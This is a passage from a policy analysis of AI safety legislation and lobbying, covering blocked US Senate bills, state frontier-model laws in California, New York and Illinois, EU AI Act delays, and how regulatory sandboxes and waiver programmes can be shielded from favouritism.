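Senators then tried to pass two safety bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block by objecting. In mid-September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that the attempt failed. On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable technical standards and get access to new frontier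 models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have 30 days to report safety incidents, or 72 hours for those that posed an imminent threat to national security.

Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He said federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork of state laws" and that Congress should not legislate hastily. He added that he was still working with Thune and Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)).

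Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked both bills. The senators' objections are weak evidence that companies control Congress. They don't show how a full vote would have gone, and Cruz's reasons match positions he has held for years. The objections also came just after several of the largest developers had publicly asked for legislation.

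That doesn't prove the companies wanted these particular bills. A chief executive can sincerely call for regulation and still oppose giving officials a model 45 days before release. Wei and colleagues noted that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to want a federal law. After Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow development, four paying subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that the leading developers had broken antitrust law by coordinating. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would reduce that legal risk and prevent a rival from gaining by ignoring the slowdown.

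On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised to set up internal controls and dedicated oversight teams, hire independent auditors, and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings. Roll Call reported that the text left open the possibility of making these promises legally binding later.

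The accord suited the companies because it let them promise some of the precautions that a law might demand without exposing them to fines. Johnson described it as a statement of principles "on behalf of the industry". Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." His answer fits Kwak's theory that officials defer to people of high status. But Trump already opposed new rules, so he might have preferred a voluntary accord no matter who ran the companies.

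In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, as part of what *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) called an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight. Officials lifted the controls around the start of July. This is one of the few cases in which the federal government has freed a named developer's models from a restriction, but the restriction was only weeks old, so Anthropic roughly returned to its May position. There is no public evidence that anyone demanded payment from Anthropic, though the episode could look like rent extraction.

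### How state bills changed before they became law

The best evidence that companies have obtained weaker safety laws comes from California and New York.

| State | Earlier version | Law that took its place |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and more for later violations. | SB 53. Developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. No outside audit. Fines of up to $1 million per violation. |
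| New York | RAISE Act as legislators passed it in June 2025. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million. | RAISE Act as amended. Developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million. |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

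OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models, whether or not people used them in risky settings, even though smaller models could prove just as dangerous. Many people outside the large companies shared his doubts, including some prominent AI researchers, developers of open-source software and several California Democrats in Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi.

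Newsom then asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models, and their report emphasised transparency. SB 53 followed that approach. An early version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Some of the companies that had opposed SB 1047 still objected, but Newsom signed the bill. Those companies had delayed regulation by a year and ended up with lighter duties, but they were still regulated.

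In New York, companies had more success after the legislature had voted. The state's governor can negotiate changes to a bill in exchange for signing it, and the legislature then passes the changes separately. Technology companies and their trade groups urged Governor Hochul to veto or weaken the RAISE Act, and she proposed replacing much of its text with language from SB 53. The final version dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. It also moved the law's effective date from March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed the bill, to January 2027.

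This is the strongest case of companies winning relief from an AI safety law. Both chambers had approved stricter duties, Governor Hochul changed them after hearing from the industry, and the changes matched many companies' wish to avoid different rules in each state. But Hochul also had her own reasons. She argued that New York and California should set a common standard, and Trump's executive order, signed during the final negotiations, gave her a reason to avoid making New York the easiest target for a federal lawsuit. The bill's sponsors also won some concessions, including a much shorter deadline for incident reports than California's and a new state office to oversee developers.

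In Illinois, by contrast, the governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, which copies much of the other two laws and adds the yearly outside audit that California had left out. Companies have until 2028 before the audits begin, but the law is a setback for any developer that hoped SB 53 would be the upper limit on state regulation.

California has gone further since SB 53, and the companies that helped defeat SB 1047 have not stopped the state from returning to AI regulation every year. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. On September 30 he signed 13 more AI bills, including one that bars employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers. He vetoed others, such as a bill to restrict replacing mental health workers with AI.

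### The European Union's AI Act

Companies had unusually good access to officials while the EU was drafting its AI Act. One expert told Wei and colleagues that industry accounted for 77 percent of the AI meetings that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023. Other experts described attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model would count as advanced.

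The French developer Mistral came close to seeking relief for itself. Experts in the study said that Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former senior French official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for developers of general-purpose models.

AI firms did not get what they wanted from the EU's AI Act. The final version, passed in 2024, imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Open-source developers received a partial exemption, but it doesn't cover the most powerful models.

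Companies had more success in delaying parts of the Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and scoring borrowers. Instead of starting in August 2026, these rules would start as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. In 2026 the European Parliament and national governments agreed to the delay.

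The reversal came within five months of the request, as one would expect if lobbying worked, but the Commission was under other pressures too. The technical standards that companies needed for compliance were far behind schedule, and several countries had not yet appointed regulators. Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. European governments also worried that their economies were falling behind.

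The delay did not cover the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. It mostly helped companies that use AI in regulated settings, such as employers and lenders. The same kinds of company would gain most from waivers under Cruz's bill, though in Europe every company got the extra time without applying.

### Is the absence of a law a form of relief?

AI companies have won little relief from laws already in force. Congress has not overridden any state's AI law, none of the three states has repealed its frontier law, and no state has excused a named developer from one. Companies have won much more relief from requirements in bills that legislators proposed or passed, including lower fines in two states and freedom from federal testing before release. A year's delay in a safety duty is worth as much to a company as a year's waiver, and it leaves the public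 equally exposed if the duty would have worked.

But it is much harder to show that anyone bought the absence of a law. Congress fails to act on most subjects, and Baumgartner and his colleagues found that blocking a change is far easier than making one. A bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly despite bipartisan support. When a reporter asked Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, about AI legislation, he replied by asking whether Congress had even passed a budget. Technology companies also lobbied on some of these issues, so the comparison doesn't rule out their influence, but it does mean that the lack of an AI safety law needs no special explanation.

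Delay also differs from a waiver because it leaves every company equally free of the law, so none gains an advantage over its competitors. Anthropic has funded support for candidates who favour stronger safeguards, yet it has been as free of federal testing requirements as Meta. Inaction is therefore a poor example of the favouritism that critics of Cruz's bill fear, even if it leaves the public with less protection.

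Companies have had more success with governors than with Congress. Newsom and Hochul could each reject a bill or demand changes alone, whereas a preemption law had to pass both chambers. This is consistent with the difference between tariff exemptions and votes in Congress, and it is a reason to look closely at any system that lets one official make the final decision. Two governors are a small sample, though, and both made their decisions in public on bills that attracted national attention. An OSTP Director ruling on a single company's waiver would usually face less scrutiny.

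The new Congress, which takes office on 3 January 2027, will be less friendly to companies that want light rules. Democrats will control both chambers, and Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee, so his waiver bill is unlikely to advance. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that members have shown an appetite for what it calls "heavy-handed" regulation, but that their bills would have to survive a veto by Trump.

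If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. They would need four Republican senators just to end a filibuster. Some Republicans might join them. Josh Hawley of Missouri has called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, and he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have pressed for a vote on their AI bill. But Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found divisions within both parties.

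Companies that still want preemption will probably have to accept stricter federal duties to win Democratic votes. For a company that wants no new federal law, Trump's veto will matter more than it did when Republicans controlled both chambers and could keep bills from reaching him. Such a company could focus its lobbying on Trump alone, who has already accepted large gifts from the industry for causes he cares about.

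## What have sandboxes done in practice, and what makes a waiver hard to buy?

Cruz's bill may lapse in January, but other governments have run sandboxes for up to ten years. Those sandboxes give some idea of what firms gain from special treatment and how officials choose which firms get it.

### The British sandbox and its imitators

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, opened its sandbox in 2016 and decides which firms to admit. *The Sandbox Paradox*, by Knight and Mitchell, lists the relief it can offer: a restricted licence, a waiver or modification of its rules, advice on how a rule applies to the firm, and a "no-action letter", in which the regulator says it does not plan to act against a particular activity. The FCA favours products that are new or significantly different from those already on sale, and it agrees with each firm how many customers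 may take part.

Joining a sandbox seems to help firms. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) could separate the effect of joining from general market trends because firms entered the sandbox at different times. Firms that entered raised about 15 percent more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

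Investors may have responded because the FCA's scrutiny gave them better information about young firms and reduced the legal uncertainty, or because they took admission as a stamp of approval. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a sceptical review of the first decade, the law professor Allen points out that the researchers did not rule out the second explanation. If it is right, some of the money might otherwise have gone to an equally good firm outside the sandbox. However, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found evidence that the same programme also benefited others besides the participants.

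None of this shows whether the public gained. Cornelli and colleagues cautioned that sandboxes cost public money and that raising capital for young firms is only one of several goals. Allen also cites a 2019 report, partly by a United Nations working group, in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. The same report found that regulators did not need a live trial to settle most of the legal questions that came up. Many financial agencies already have advice offices, known as innovation hubs, that answer such questions without waiving any rules.

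Allen describes research by the legal scholar Doug Sarro on Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. Provincial regulators kept platforms on special terms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a new danger only if it resembled a familiar one or had already hurt customers badly enough to attract public attention.

Nobody appears to have shown that political donors got into any of these programmes more easily. But the main evaluations measured funding, survival and patents, and did not compare the political ties of firms that got in with those of firms that did not. Knight and Mitchell, who take the risk of favouritism seriously, acknowledged that there was little data to test it with.

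### AI sandboxes in Utah, Texas and Europe

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it relax state requirements for AI trials. According to the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, a company signs an agreement with both the office and the agency that already regulates its field, so the agency must also consent. The agreement adjusts how one specific rule applies and lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of the same length.

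To enter the sandbox, a company must convince the office that it has the skill and money to run the trial, that the likely benefits to consumers outweigh the risks, that it can monitor and reduce those risks, and that the trial is small and short enough for the risks involved. The applicant also supplies a working version that the office tries to make fail, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The office audits the trial once it starts and can end the agreement at any time.

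By January 2026 the office had signed agreements with three companies, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. None of the three was a large AI developer.

- ElizaChat makes a mental health app for teenagers. If the app strays into conversations that would require a therapist's licence, the company has 30 days to correct the problem, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* records.
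- Dentacor makes a tool that helps to diagnose certain dental conditions.
- Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The agreement covers 192 medications.

Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI* reports that Utah chose prescription renewals as an early test partly because the clinical risk was low. The state has since added more pilots and brought in outside evaluators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) argues that health care is where AI could bring large benefits soonest, and that rules written before AI are much of what holds it back there.

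These agreements give some support to the claim that sandboxes help small companies. They are too few to reveal a pattern of favouritism, and no study has looked for one.

Texas opened its AI sandbox in January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources runs it, but a company also needs approval from any agency that regulates its product. Participants can test a system for up to 36 months, or longer if the department extends the trial, without a licence or other authorisation they would normally need. The department cannot waive the prohibitions in the statute that created the sandbox, such as the one on AI designed to encourage people to harm themselves. It is too early to judge the results or the choice of participants.

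The sandboxes required by the EU's AI Act offer less relief. National authorities run them and advise developers on how to comply. A developer that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage it causes. The original deadline for each country to have a sandbox running, alone or with others, was 2 August 2026, so there is little track record.

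Joint sandboxes may prove difficult. Allen recounts that an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Nine of the 38 applicants passed the assessment, and two reached live testing. The network had not run a second round when she wrote.

### How a sandbox can favour its members

Knight and Mitchell call their argument a paradox because a sandbox must give firms something valuable to attract them, and that benefit can put their rivals at a disadvantage. Suppose two lenders want to offer the same service. One gets a limited licence through a sandbox and starts signing up customers. The other spends the same months, and more money, applying for a full licence. By the time the second lender opens, the first has a brand, loyal customers and perhaps new investors.

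The favoured firm may also get free advice from the regulator's staff, while its rival pays lawyers for a less certain answer. Officials who have worked closely with a firm may come to see it as well-meaning and treat it more gently than an outsider that breaks the same rule.

These advantages give a firm reason to lobby even after it has been admitted. Knight and Mitchell point out that members gain most when membership is small, so they have an incentive to press the regulator to keep others out. An official could also limit places to get more from each applicant, which is the rent extraction McChesney described.

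Knight and Mitchell think a well-designed sandbox could be worth its risks. They want regulators to admit firms freely, explain refusals, make trials no longer than their purpose requires, and publish what they learn. The argument applies especially to Cruz's bill, because ten years is long enough for a head start to become a dominant position.

### The case for broad waiver powers

The legal paper *In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) defends statutes that let officials waive central requirements that Congress itself wrote. Its examples include the No Child Left Behind Act, an education law, and the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law.

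They argue that Congress struggles to revise old statutes, especially when different parties control different parts of the government. If officials can waive a requirement that stops working, Congress can write a detailed one with less risk. Legislators who disagree are also more likely to compromise, because the losing side knows that the requirement can change.

The detail also helps courts review waivers, because judges can ask whether a waiver serves the purpose of a specific requirement better than the requirement itself does. They have little to measure an agency's decision against when Congress merely tells the agency to do something sensible. Peter Shane, reviewing the article for Jotwell, found this argument persuasive. It should be even stronger for agency rules, which come with a published explanation and a record of evidence that statutes often lack.

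Barron and Rakoff argue that, unless Congress provides otherwise, officials should explain why a waiver would advance the statute's purposes better than the original requirement. They don't consider a change of president a sufficient reason. They praise the education law for barring waivers on ten subjects and for allowing a waiver to continue past four years only if it had been effective.

In one respect, Cruz's bill is more modest than the laws Barron and Rakoff defend, since it covers only agency rules. But its stated purpose, to encourage AI development, jobs and innovation, differs from that of most rules it could waive. An official could grant a lender relief from Regulation B because it would advance AI, without claiming any benefit to borrowers. Barron and Rakoff accept that Congress may authorise waivers for a different purpose if it does so explicitly. A court would then lose much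 of the standard for judging waivers that makes their defence attractive.

Barron and Rakoff's leading example also has critics. In autumn 2011 the Education Secretary offered to waive the education law for states that adopted policies he favoured, although those policies had already stalled in Congress. When Barron and Rakoff wrote, 38 states had applied, 33 had won approval and one had been refused. Black (2015), in *Federalizing Education by Waiver?*, argues that states had no choice because 80 percent of their schools faced serious penalties.

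Although no money changed hands and the policies may have been good ones, the episode shows how an official who can waive a requirement may demand a donation or some other favour in return. Barron and Rakoff themselves expected lobbyists to target waiver powers. The applicants here were states, whose requests attract press coverage and whose governors can complain publicly, but a company that felt pressured to do the administration a favour might prefer to keep quiet.

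### Older waiver systems

American safety agencies have granted exemptions to individual companies for decades, usually under statutes that demand more than Cruz's bill would.

An employer seeking a permanent exemption from an Occupational Safety and Health Administration standard must prove that its own method would keep workers as safe as the standard would. It has to notify its employees, who can ask for a hearing, and the agency publishes the application for comment. Employees can later ask the agency to change or revoke the exemption. An employer that needs more time to comply can get a temporary exemption, normally for up to a year.

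The Federal Railroad Administration may waive a safety rule if doing so is in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety". It publishes waiver requests, takes comments and must make public its reasons for granting a waiver. Companies can challenge a refusal, and in 2023 a federal appeals court found that the agency had not adequately justified refusing to expand a waiver that let the railway BNSF replace some visual track inspections with automated ones.

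The EPA sets one of the most demanding tests for an exemption. To be exempt from the ban on injecting untreated hazardous waste deep underground, a company must show, usually with computer models, that the waste will stay in the injection zone for 10,000 years or become harmless before it escapes. The EPA publishes its proposed decision and takes comments before making it final.

But another EPA programme shows that leaving decisions to the agency is not enough. Small oil refineries can ask to be excused from blending biofuel into petrol and diesel if the requirement would cause them "disproportionate economic hardship". The EPA approved seven requests for 2015 and 35 for 2017, and kept the recipients' names secret as confidential business information. Reuters reported in April 2018 that one exemption had gone to a refinery controlled by Carl Icahn, a billionaire who had advised Trump on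 regulation until the previous August.

The refinery may well have met the legal test, but outsiders could not tell without seeing the applications and the EPA's reasons. In 2019 a federal appeals court dismissed a biofuel group's challenge to the way the EPA handled these requests, but complained of "intentionally shrouded and hidden agency law" that could leave people with no way to sue.

### What makes a waiver harder to buy

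These systems suggest eight safeguards. Each makes favouritism harder to practise or easier to detect, but each also has a drawback, which is often worst for small companies.

A waiver is harder to buy if the expert agency has the final decision, because a company then has to persuade scientists and lawyers, and a friend in the White House is less useful. The agency's staff know why they wrote the rule and share the blame if a waiver hurts someone. The National Taxpayers Union, which supports sandboxes in principle, would replace a single central programme with several for particular sectors.

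The drawback of letting an agency decide on waivers from its own rules is that it may defend an outdated rule because it wrote it. Allen warns of the opposite problem, in which officials become a "cheerleader" for firms they have chosen to nurture. A White House office could still ask the agency to reconsider a refusal, even without the power to overrule it.

**Officials publish their criteria.** Precise criteria leave an official with less discretion to sell. Australia's original sandbox for financial firms left the least. A firm that met fixed conditions, including limits on customers and money at risk, could start once it had notified the regulator. Since September 2020 the regulator has had 30 days to object, and it can later remove a firm that does not meet the criteria.

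Precise criteria are easier to write for familiar products than for new kinds of AI. A rule can limit how much a customer may invest, but the danger from a diagnostic system may depend on details that nobody foresaw. Knight and Mitchell note that large companies may also lobby for criteria that suit them.

A waiver is harder to buy when applications and the reasons for decisions are public, because rivals and reporters can compare similar requests and ask why officials treated them differently. Reasons for refusals matter as much as reasons for approvals, since comparing the two can reveal favouritism.

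Publication may expose trade secrets, which would hurt a start-up with one product most. As a compromise, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy publishes signed agreements but treats application materials as protected records, according to its *Contact Us* page. This protects companies but makes it hard for outsiders to compare successful applicants with rejected ones. Publication can also come late. Utah signed the Doctronic agreement in October 2025 and announced it the following January, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.

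**Outsiders may comment before the decision.** Comments partly remedy information capture by giving officials evidence that did not come from the applicant. A patients' group might know of injuries from a similar device, and a competitor might know that a supposedly impossible requirement can be met.

Public comment takes time, but an agency could take comments for 30 days while its staff reviewed an application. Nuro waited from October 2018 to February 2020 for its exemption, and much of that delay had nothing to do with public comment. Established companies might also use the comment period to obstruct a new competitor, which would then have to pay experts to answer them.

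A waiver is worth less as a private favour if every firm in the same position can quickly get the same relief. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2019 sandbox let trade associations help their members apply, and let a company seek the same treatment as a competitor with a similar product.

This safeguard brings back free riding, because a company may wait for another to pay for the first application. It can also turn a small trial into an industry-wide suspension of the rule before anyone knows whether the product is safe. Capping the total number of customers would limit the danger, but officials would then have to ration places.

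A waiver programme could publish a log of its meetings with outsiders, as the White House office that reviews draft rules already does. It could also require each applicant to list political gifts from the company and its senior executives. An official who met a donor the day before overruling an agency would then have to expect questions.

For most small companies this would mean a short form. But money can pass through nonprofits that do not name their donors. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule offers a stronger model. It generally bars investment advisers from earning fees from a government client for two years after giving more than a small sum to officials who can influence the choice of adviser. A similar rule for waivers would punish some companies for donations unrelated to their applications, and someone would probably challenge it as a restriction on political speech.

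**Courts can review decisions to grant waivers as well as decisions to refuse them.** If only refusals can be challenged, an official who wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to approve everything. Reviewing both removes that bias, and a judge can require the official to explain why they rejected the agency's advice.

Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and the threat of one can scare investors away from a start-up. A short filing deadline would help. A clear statement of who may sue would also help, because people a waiver might harm often cannot show that harm in advance.

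**Waivers end by default.** To keep a waiver, a company has to reapply and show what the trial achieved, and a new administration can review a favour granted by the last one. But expiry creates uncertainty for investors, and each renewal gives an official another chance to ask for something in return. Utah limits this second problem by allowing only two extensions, after which the ordinary rule applies.

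Any of these procedures can become too expensive for the companies that sandboxes are supposed to help. The Mercatus Center's *Missouri Should Consider Creating a Regulatory Sandbox* warned that even a $5,000 application fee might discourage firms. Simpler procedures for small, low-risk trials would keep costs down, but the rules would need to prevent companies from splitting a large project into small ones to qualify.

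### How the SANDBOX Act and the tariff exemptions compare

The SANDBOX Act partly includes several of these safeguards. The table compares it with the exemptions from tariffs on Chinese goods, where Fotak and colleagues found that Republican donors did better than similar applicants.

| Safeguard | SANDBOX Act | Tariff exemptions, 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agency decides | Partly: the agency rules first, but the OSTP Director can overrule a refusal | Partly: the trade office had the expertise, but it is part of the president's executive office |
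| Published criteria | Yes for judging risk, after public comment; the test on appeal is loose | Yes, but loose |
| Public applications and reasons | Partly: written reasons, with materials going to Congress once a year | Applications public; reasons brief |
| Outsiders may comment | No general right to comment on an application | Yes, for two weeks |
| Same relief for similar firms | Yes for waivers the Director proposes; otherwise each firm applies alone | Yes, for all importers of the product |
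| Contacts and donations disclosed | No special rule | No special rule |
| Courts can review grants and refusals | Yes for agencies' decisions; unclear for the Director's rulings on appeal | No special provision |
| Waivers end by default | Weakly: two-year terms, but the Director must usually renew, up to ten years | Yes, after a year, though officials extended some |

The bill requires more transparency than some critics have acknowledged. Under the text Congress published, the Director's annual report to Congress would have to include "all applicant, Director, and agency materials related to the Program". This seems to cover rejected applications as well as successful ones, though another clause protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Companies would also have to report on each trial soon after it began, around the halfway point and before it ended. But the bill does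 not require the Director to publish the annual report, and a waiver could be almost a year old before Congress read about it.

Its safeguards are weakest on appeal, the stage that worries critics most. The Director, who decides appeals, is more likely than the agency head to be doing a favour for the White House, but the duty to consult outsiders and the clearest right to court review apply to the agency head's decision.

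The tariff programme is a reason not to rely on a long list of safeguards. Its criteria and applications were public, outsiders could object, and relief applied to every importer of the same product and had an expiry date, yet donors still did better. Several of these safeguards were probably weaker than they looked. An official could justify almost any decision under criteria as broad as severe harm to American interests, and few outsiders could keep up with more than 52,000 requests. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the trade office had not fully documented its procedures for making decisions.

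Importers also had reason to seek favours when they shared the relief from an exemption. A company that bought large quantities of a product still gained a great deal, even if its smaller competitors gained too.

The steel and aluminium programme, where donations made no detectable difference, was also checked by an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. That may partly explain its better record. Cruz's bill would not give any inspector general a specific role in policing waivers.

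Public records at least let researchers find the problem. Fotak and colleagues could compare donors with other applicants because the government had published requests and decisions, and election law had made the companies' PAC donations public. But their study appeared in 2025, about five years after the last of those applications and long after the exemptions had saved their recipients money. Researchers might learn of biased safety waivers just as late, after people had been hurt.
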